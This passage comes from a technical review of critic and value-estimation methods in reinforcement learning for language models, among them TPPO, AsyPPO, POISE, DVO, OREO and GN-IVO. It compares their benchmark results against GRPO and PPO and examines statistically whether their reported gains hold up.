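| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
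| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO scored 7.0 points higher than PPO on the 4B model and 8.4 points higher on the 8B model. With only one answer per problem, where GRPO cannot form a group, TPPO scored 10.1 points higher than PPO on Qwen3-4B and 7.5 points higher on Qwen3-8B-Base.

The measured improvement in tracking is much smaller. With the policy fixed and only the critics trained, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. During joint training, the advantage over PPO's critic grew to between 4 and 7 points, but TPPO's critic was still far from tracking a solution reliably.

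TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, but this does not show that TPPO assigns credit better. With $\lambda$ = 1, the advantage is the reward minus the predicted value. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one, however poor the prediction. An ordinary critic has no such limit, so it can predict 1.1 for a correct answer and get the sign wrong.

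More accurate value levels are a more likely explanation for TPPO's gains. On answers to AIME problems, its predictions were closer to the true values than PPO's at every position, and with $\lambda$ = 1 the advantage depends directly on the value level. Training was also steadier, with smaller gradients. An ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy did better than one trained with squared error, but worse than TPPO. TPPO trained with squared error deteriorated early, so the cumulative design does not help by itself.

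The baselines may have been weak too. Shan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, and the two papers share six benchmarks. On those six, TPPO averages 50.1% and its GRPO baseline 43.4%, but GRPO in the GenAC experiments averages almost the same as TPPO. The training problems, batch sizes and sampling settings differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but much of TPPO's lead might disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

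### AsyPPO: two small critics

Asymmetric PPO (AsyPPO) reduces the computing resources needed for training by using critics much smaller than the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less well than a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics barely helped at first because they made nearly identical predictions. Both had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same answers.

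AsyPPO trains each critic on different data. The paper's abstract describes separate sets of prompts, but the method divides the answers to each problem, so both critics see every problem and learn from different solutions. Splitting by problem could make the critics diverge erratically. PPO then uses the average of the two predictions. Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could guide a policy with 14 billion, which a single critic of that size could not do reliably. Compared with full-sized PPO, the setup used about 20% less peak memory and saved around 20 seconds per step.

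Liu and colleagues report that AsyPPO beat classic PPO by more than 6 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and by about 3 points with the 8B and 14B models. It also beat GRPO by about 3 points on the 14B model. But the method changes the policy's loss as well as the critic. It skips the update in the 20% of states where the two critics agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn there. It also excludes the 20% where they disagree most from the entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied output. In separate tests that used every answer for four updates, the first change added about 6 points, and the second added about 7 compared with an ordinary entropy bonus. Each gain is about as large as the method's whole reported lead over PPO on the 4B model, so better values are unlikely to account for most of that lead.

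The paper also found that larger critics gave better policies, whereas Shan and colleagues found that larger critics did not predict values more accurately. Both results can be true if larger critics helped for some reason other than accuracy. Random variation could also explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues list testing more random seeds as future work.

### POISE: reading values from the policy itself

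*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which estimates value without a second language model. It uses a linear regression to predict the expected reward for the problem as a whole from internal activations that the policy already computes while writing an answer. The inputs are these activations, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. POISE doesn't estimate values for partial solutions, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage, as in GRPO.

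Using an answer's own activations to set its baseline would bias training. If the regression predicted perfectly whether the answer was right, the baseline would equal the reward, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two answers per problem and uses the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other. In a test on Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 50.1% over seven mathematics benchmarks. A version that used each answer's own activations averaged 40.7%, and one that used only the prompt's activations averaged 47.5%.

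The aim is to train on more problems at once. If a batch has $B$ answers, with $m$ for each problem, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\big(\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b\big),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation among answers to one problem and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between problems. For a baseline of given quality, fewer answers per problem means less noise. GRPO needs a larger $m$ to get a good baseline, and POISE avoids that trade-off. Choi and colleagues also tested its value estimates outside mathematics.

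PPO with a full-sized critic and a value for every token scored 49.3% in the same test, 0.8 points below POISE. SPPO, which also uses one value per problem, matched or slightly beat PPO in the TPPO experiments. These comparisons suggest that an ordinary critic's token-level values add very little to a good estimate of the problem's difficulty, as expected if the critic cannot detect whether a solution is improving.

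### Whether more accurate values explain the gains

VinePPO and GenAC provide the clearest evidence that accurate values matter, because each changed the source of the values and left the rest of PPO largely alone. VinePPO shows that better credit assignment within an answer can help, though it was tested on short solutions and needed much more sampling. GenAC's gain is about one point, from a single run. TPPO also changes only the critic, but its large gain is more consistent with a more accurate overall level of values than with successful tracking of each step. VAPO and AsyPPO made other changes to training that could explain most or all of their improvement.

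None of the learned critics has therefore been shown to credit a good step in a failed solution, as the A/B tree suggests a value function should. The main GenAC and TPPO experiments used $\lambda$ = 1, where the advantage formula would not allow this even with perfect values. A lower $\lambda$ would allow it, but relies on the step-to-step changes in value that critics predict worst. TPPO still outperformed PPO at $\lambda$ = 0.95, and also at $\lambda$ = 0 when the researchers treated segments as steps, which is some evidence that its critic provides usable information about those changes.

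### The case for staying critic-free

Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence on when to do without a critic. They compared PPO and GRPO with the same policy loss in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, while varying the number of answers per update. GRPO's gradient is noisy but points in nearly the right direction on average. PPO's is often less noisy, but errors in the critic can tilt it. They approximate the expected agreement between an estimated gradient and the true one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, as

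$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the agreement that remains with unlimited data, $\nu$ measures the noise and $B$ is the number of answers. Suppose PPO has $c$ = 0.8 and $\nu$ = 100, while GRPO has $c$ = 1 and $\nu$ = 1,000. With 10 answers, the agreement is 0.24 for PPO and 0.10 for GRPO. They are equal at 1,500 answers, and at 10,000 GRPO leads by 0.95 to 0.80.

The mathematics experiments on Qwen2.5-3B followed this pattern. The best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or 4,096. A higher $\lambda$ kept PPO competitive for longer because it reduces the influence of the critic's errors. In simulated control tasks, a $\lambda$ of 1 performed almost the same as the highest length-adjusted setting, so the critic was useful there mainly as a baseline.

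A critic helps more on longer tasks. In a pendulum-balancing task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when each attempt had 5 actions, 256 when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200. When language-model agents worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 answers per update, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

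The choice also depends on the computing budget. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. GRPO is therefore a reasonable default for short mathematics solutions and large batches, while a critic is more likely to justify its extra computation when each answer is long and takes a lot of computation to generate. An ordinary critic might do worse than these results suggest, because Wei and colleagues gave theirs information the policy did not have, including the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics and the grading tests in the terminal tasks.

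## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models

Most of the evidence for value-based training comes from mathematics tests that resemble the training problems. The gains could carry over in four ways: to new problems of the same kind, to subjects left out of training, to training in a different domain, and to other base models or sizes. The table groups the main results in these four categories. Each lead is the margin over the best method without learned values in the same experiment. One such method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

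| Question | Evidence | Lead over the best rival without values |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the trained kind | DVO on AGIEval-Math, three models | +1.5, +3.6, +3.4 points |
| New problems of the trained kind | DVO on SciQ, after training on similar questions | +0.8 points |
| Subjects not trained on | ReVal on GPQA science questions, after mathematics, two models | +4.5, +4.4 points |
| Subjects not trained on | POISE on LiveBench, after six other domains, two models | −0.4, −3.1 points |
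| Subjects not trained on | POISE on IFEval, after the same six domains, two models | +0.9, −1.7 points |
| Training in a different domain | OREO on ALFWorld household tasks, seen and unseen rooms | +1.4, +9.7 points |
| Training in a different domain | DVO on three sets of commonsense questions | +0.8, +0.3, −0.3 points |
| Training in a different domain | POISE on a mixture of domains, Qwen3-4B | +1.4 points |
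| Training in a different domain | GN-IVO on dialogue, two models | +0.06, +1.36 on a reward model's scale |
| Training in a different domain | GN-IVO on summaries, two models | −0.05, +0.17 on a reward model's scale |
| Other base models or sizes | DVO on MATH, models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters | +1.6, +2.4, +3.6 points |
| Other base models or sizes | POISE on the same mixture of domains, OLMo-3-7B | +1.6 points |

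### New mathematics problems

Zhang and colleagues kept AGIEval-Math, a set of competition problems, out of DVO's training and used it to test generalisation. The scores are percentages correct:

| Method | DeepSeekMath 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 43.5 | 23.9 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 44.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 43.2 | 24.3 | 35.5 |
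| Step-DPO | 43.3 | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| DVO | 46.3 | 27.9 | 38.9 |

DVO came first with every model on AGIEval-Math, and its leads were about as large as on MATH. However, this is only a mild test of whether the gains carry over, because the two tests probably contain very similar problems. In 16 of the 18 cases in the table, the AGIEval-Math score is within 1.5 points of the same model's score on MATH.

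AGIEval-Math has about 1,000 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two scores (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) is about two points. The 3.6-point lead with Llama 3 8B is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. The results are in the same direction for all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the models were all tested on the same problems.

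### Science questions after mathematics training

Wang, Li and colleagues trained ReVal only on mathematics, but also tested it on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. ReVal scored 33.3% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 24.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 28.8% and 20.4% for GRPO. ReVal also led GRPO by 4.6 points when the DeepSeek model was trained on a single answer per problem. They also tested TBRM, whose original results came from six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 27.3% with the DeepSeek model and 19.9% with the Qwen model, slightly below GRPO in both cases.

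These gains may have little to do with scientific reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored 15.8% and 12.8% before training, which suggests that the checker rejected many answers because they were unfinished or not in the expected form. A model that learned to finish its answer and put it in the required box would score higher without knowing more or reasoning better. Even after ReVal training, the Qwen model did no better than guessing. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of the gain comes from format.

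Wang, Li and colleagues also used a small test, with at most 100 questions and 16 sampled answers to each. Sampling more answers reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but it can't make up for having few questions. ReVal's 4.5-point lead with the DeepSeek model would be about 2.8 standard errors if all the questions were equally hard, but only 0.7 if each model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong. The actual figure is somewhere between these, and comparing the two methods question by question could narrow the range.

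POISE predicts one value per problem from the language model's internal activations. Choi, Ahn and colleagues trained with it on six domains and also tested it on subjects outside the training. They used LiveBench, which covers reasoning, language and data analysis, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

POISE's advantage in the domains it trained on did not reliably extend to other kinds of task. On LiveBench, POISE raised Qwen3-4B from 39.6% to 45.4%, but RLOO reached 45.8% without a value estimator. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, POISE scored 33.5%, below both RLOO at 35.0% and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, at 36.6%. On IFEval, every method left Qwen3-4B below its starting score of 83.2%, though POISE lost the least, finishing at 81.7%. With OLMo, POISE lowered the IFEval score from 78.6% to 77.3%, while DAPO raised it to 78.9%.

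### Household tasks

In its original paper, OREO's only test outside mathematics was ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The model writes its reasoning and an action such as "go to desk 1". It succeeds if it completes the task within 40 steps.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned MiniCPM-2B, a small open model, on expert solutions with written reasoning. The model then attempted each training task five times and received a reward of 1 for each success. The table gives success rates in per cent:

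| Method | Seen rooms, 140 tasks | Unseen rooms, 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 80.7 | 79.1 |

OREO's advantage over rejection sampling comes almost entirely from unseen rooms, since it completed only two more tasks in rooms like those in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage in unseen rooms to learning from failures, which rejection sampling discards. That is plausible, but OREO also made three passes through its data while DPO and rejection sampling made one, which may explain some of the difference.

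In the unseen rooms, OREO completed 106 tasks and DPO 93. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791 \times 0.209 + 0.694 \times 0.306}{134}} \approx 0.053,$$

or 5.3 points. The 9.7-point lead is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. Combining the seen and unseen tasks gives OREO 219 successes out of 274 and rejection sampling 203, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.

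The models faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison, which counts only the tasks that one model completed and the other failed, could be more informative. If the models' results were independent, they would differ on about 52 of the 134 unseen tasks. If OREO and DPO had differed on only 25, with OREO completing 19 of them and DPO 6, the same lead would be 2.6 standard errors. The paper gives only the totals, so we cannot tell how many tasks they differed on.

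Detecting a smaller lead takes a much larger test. When success rates are near 75%, an unpaired comparison needs about 600 tasks for a five-point lead to reach two standard errors, and about 15,000 for a one-point lead.

Wang and colleagues also used OREO's value network while the model carried out tasks. At each step, the model proposed several actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. Beam search was not possible because the model cannot know in advance how the simulator will respond. Success rates rose quickly as the number of proposals increased to about five, then levelled off.

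### Commonsense questions

DVO's lead was much smaller on commonsense questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one round on about 7,000 questions from three collections: OpenBookQA, CSQA and ARC-Challenge. They kept a fourth collection, SciQ, for testing only. The scores are percentages correct:

| Test | Starting model | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | Step-DPO | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
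| OpenBookQA | 81.2 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| CSQA | 74.1 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.7 | 73.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| SciQ | 90.7 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

Step-DPO scored highest on ARC-Challenge, and DVO led the other tests by less than one point. Step-DPO's 0.3-point lead equals three or four of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions, and DVO's 0.8-point lead on OpenBookQA equals about four of 500. The results are consistent with DVO, KTO and Step-DPO being equally good on these tasks.

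The smaller leads have several possible explanations. The mathematics experiments ran for three rounds, and the starting model already answered most of the commonsense questions correctly. Guessing may also make good and bad steps differ less in value than they do in mathematics, because with four options, even a solution that has gone completely wrong has about a 25% chance of ending in the right answer. Lucky guesses could also explain why rejection sampling lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy by 5.8 points, since it trains on every solution that reaches the right answer, including those with faulty reasoning.

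### Training on several domains at once

The POISE experiments are the broadest test of value estimation outside mathematics. Choi, Ahn and colleagues trained two models on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation. In the simulation tasks, the model must give either a program's output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output. Each domain has its own verifier. All methods had the same computing budget of two days on four GPUs for Qwen3-4B and six days for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO.

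The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 17 benchmarks, including LiveBench and IFEval. PPO used a critic as large as the policy and predicted a value at every token:

| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE and RLOO both sample two answers per problem and differ only in the baseline, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the value estimates. POISE led by 1.7 points with Qwen and 1.6 with OLMo. PPO, which also estimates values, beat both methods that do not, which suggests that the benefit of estimating values does not depend on POISE's design.

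POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing, because with each model it comes entirely from one domain. With Qwen, that domain is logic puzzles, where POISE averaged 22.3% and PPO 13.5%. Without the two logic benchmarks, PPO would be slightly ahead. With OLMo, the domain is science, where POISE scored 39.7% and PPO 34.6%.

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, POISE beat DAPO by 10.4 points with Qwen and 5.0 with OLMo. But RLOO also beat DAPO, by 6.1 and 6.8 points, so much of POISE's lead probably comes from sampling fewer answers per problem and training on more problems, rather than from its value estimates. Averaged over three programming benchmarks, POISE led RLOO by 2.4 points with Qwen and 1.4 with OLMo. PPO beat POISE by 1.3 points with Qwen but trailed it by 1.5 with OLMo.

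Training on more problems seems to matter more when they come from different domains. In a separate experiment with another OLMo model, Choi, Ahn and colleagues kept the total number of answers fixed and sampled either one or eight per problem, so sampling eight meant using fewer problems. This made the updates noisier throughout, and the difference was larger for a mixture of domains than for mathematics alone. A method that gets a good baseline from few answers should therefore be more useful in mixed training.

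POISE also scored higher than DAPO when trained directly on instruction following. On IFBench, whose test prompts contain kinds of instruction absent from training, POISE scored 39.7% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 37.7% for DAPO, a difference of about six prompts. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the scores were 17.3% and 16.7%, a difference of about two prompts. On IFEval, POISE led DAPO by 0.9 and 2.6 points, respectively.

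### Predicting success on code and tool use

A value estimator can be accurate without improving the model that uses it, so Choi, Ahn and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the estimates separately. They sampled answers from four fixed models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of programming, tool-calling and instruction-following tasks. For each pairing of model and task set, they trained POISE's estimator and a conventional critic on the same 4,096 examples, then compared their predictions with the average reward of eight answers to each new problem.

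POISE's estimator had a smaller average error than the critic in 16 of the 20 combinations and a higher correlation with the measured success rates in 18. With Qwen3-4B, its correlation was 0.61 on programming, compared with 0.06 for the critic, and 0.84 on tool calling, compared with 0.44. The estimator also worked with GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. Its correlations there ranged from 0.62 to 0.84.

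The comparison may be unfair to critics in general. This critic received only the prompt, while POISE's estimator also used activations from one sampled answer. In most cases, training the critic also meant adjusting a whole language model with only a few thousand examples, whereas POISE fitted a linear regression. The results show that a model's activations contain information about its chance of success in several domains. Because both estimators predict one value for the whole problem, the results don't establish whether either can detect a wrong step in a program or a poor choice of tool.

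### Tasks without a verifier

No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good. Choi, Jang and colleagues therefore used reward models to test GN-IVO on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. In a third task, the model wrote prompts for an image generator, and an image-text model called CLIP measured how closely each prompt matched pictures in the desired style. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better and the scale differs between tasks:

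| Method | Qwen 1.5B, dialogue | Llama 3B, dialogue | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Llama 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, image prompts | Llama 3B, image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.381 | 0.372 |
| PPO | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.81 | 0.274 | 0.287 |
| DRO | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.83 | 3.10 | 0.369 | 0.350 |
| OREO | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 2.72 | 0.261 | 0.291 |
| RLOO | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.47 | 3.18 | 0.319 | 0.349 |
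| GRPO | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 2.34 | 0.367 | 0.358 |
| GN-IVO, whole answers | 1.45 | 2.56 | 2.15 | 3.40 | 0.379 | 0.371 |
| GN-IVO | 1.65 | 3.37 | 2.42 | 3.35 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

GN-IVO, which compares partial answers, came first in four of the six columns. It beat its whole-answer version in five, most clearly on dialogue with Llama. The exception was summaries with Llama, and Choi, Jang and colleagues attribute this to the summaries being short. This comparison with the whole-answer version is the most direct evidence that GN-IVO benefits from values within an answer.

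The scores have two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained each method with three random seeds and reported the best result on the test set. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so methods with more variable results gain more from this selection. Second, the scores measure the same kind of reward that the methods were trained to increase. A higher score from a reward model does not guarantee that people would prefer the answers. In the image task, a prompt could match the style pictures without producing a better image.

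In this independent test, OREO scored below DRO, which learns one value per prompt, in all six columns, and below online DPO in five. In mathematics, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that learning values within the answer worked better than OREO's whole-answer variant. Choi, Jang and colleagues again blame an inaccurate value network. They also trained OREO on newly generated answers, one per prompt, whereas its original experiments used a fixed dataset.

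The scale of the rewards may have added to the difficulty. Preference data don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt. OREO, DRO and PPO have to learn that level, but it cancels out in GN-IVO, GRPO and DPO. A verifier's score of 1, by contrast, means the same thing for every problem.

These experiments also don't remove the need for preference labels on tasks where people's preferences define a good answer. Reward models for such tasks typically learn from human comparisons, so GN-IVO uses the labels indirectly. DPO can use the same comparisons without a reward model, so it suits cases where researchers have many preference pairs but no easy way to score new answers. The image task shows that other scores can replace human comparisons, but only to the extent that those scores reflect what people want.

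Choi, Ahn and colleagues suggest two further possibilities for POISE but have not tested either. Its estimator could learn from scores that a language model assigns using a written list of criteria, although these scores are noisier than a verifier's. It could also help build preference pairs for DPO by finding answers whose predicted values differ by a useful amount.

### Model families, random rewards and leaked test problems

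DVO led with both DeepSeekMath and Llama models, and its lead on MATH was larger with the 70B Llama model than with the 8B one. GN-IVO also improved results with both Qwen and Llama models. The evidence for TBRM, ReVal and VIMPO is narrower, because their main experiments used only Qwen models or models derived from them. One of ReVal's two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from its larger R1 model.

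Qwen2.5-Math is an unusual starting point because its scores on mathematics tests can rise substantially even when training rewards answers at random. Researchers found this in 2025, and also found that Llama models gained little from such rewards. Training may mainly bring out skills the model already has. Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong reference answers showed that correct rewards still help.

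An improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a method assigns credit well. Comparing two methods on the same model gives stronger evidence, but one method may only bring out existing skills faster. Also training the model with each method on random rewards would help measure this effect. The ReVal paper's zero-reward test of TBRM comes closest to such a control, but the paper does not report the test's accuracy results.

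Some test problems may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Other work from 2025 found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH problems word for word after seeing only the beginning. AIME 2025 is a useful check because it took place after both Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill were released. On it, TBRM and ReVal each beat GRPO with a 7B model and lost to it with a 1.5B model. Every difference was smaller than the score for one problem, so these results neither confirm nor rule out a small advantage.

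The standard errors above reflect only the limited number of test questions, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. If results for other methods and tasks vary as much as those of the ten GRPO runs by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, two runs of the same method would typically differ by one to two points. That difference is larger than any of DVO's leads on commonsense questions and about as large as POISE's average lead over RLOO.

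### Programs, web agents and larger models

The papers that introduced OREO, DVO, ReVal, VIMPO and GN-IVO do not test them on writing programs or browsing the web. Wang and colleagues name both as future work for OREO. POISE and its PPO baseline provide some evidence on programming, but POISE estimates only one value per problem and the baseline used $\lambda$ = 1, so neither result tests whether crediting individual steps helps a model write better code.

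Evidence on tool use is similarly limited. ShiQ's lead at calling software functions was measured on only 40 test examples. POISE's tool-calling experiment measured predictions without training the model on the task.

The strongest evidence on long agent tasks comes from Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, where the critic helped only with smaller batches and had access to the grading tests. Replaying old answers, as ReVal does, should save the most time on long tasks, because each new attempt takes a long time. Wang, Li and colleagues give this as a main reason for developing ReVal, but tested it only on single-turn problems.

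Evidence for larger models is also limited. The largest model in the papers on OREO, DVO, ReVal, VIMPO and GN-IVO is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained with DVO. The POISE experiments reached 120 billion parameters only in tests of value prediction. *S3AC* shows that much larger critics are feasible, but no one has tested whether methods that build values into the policy's own loss keep their advantage at that scale.
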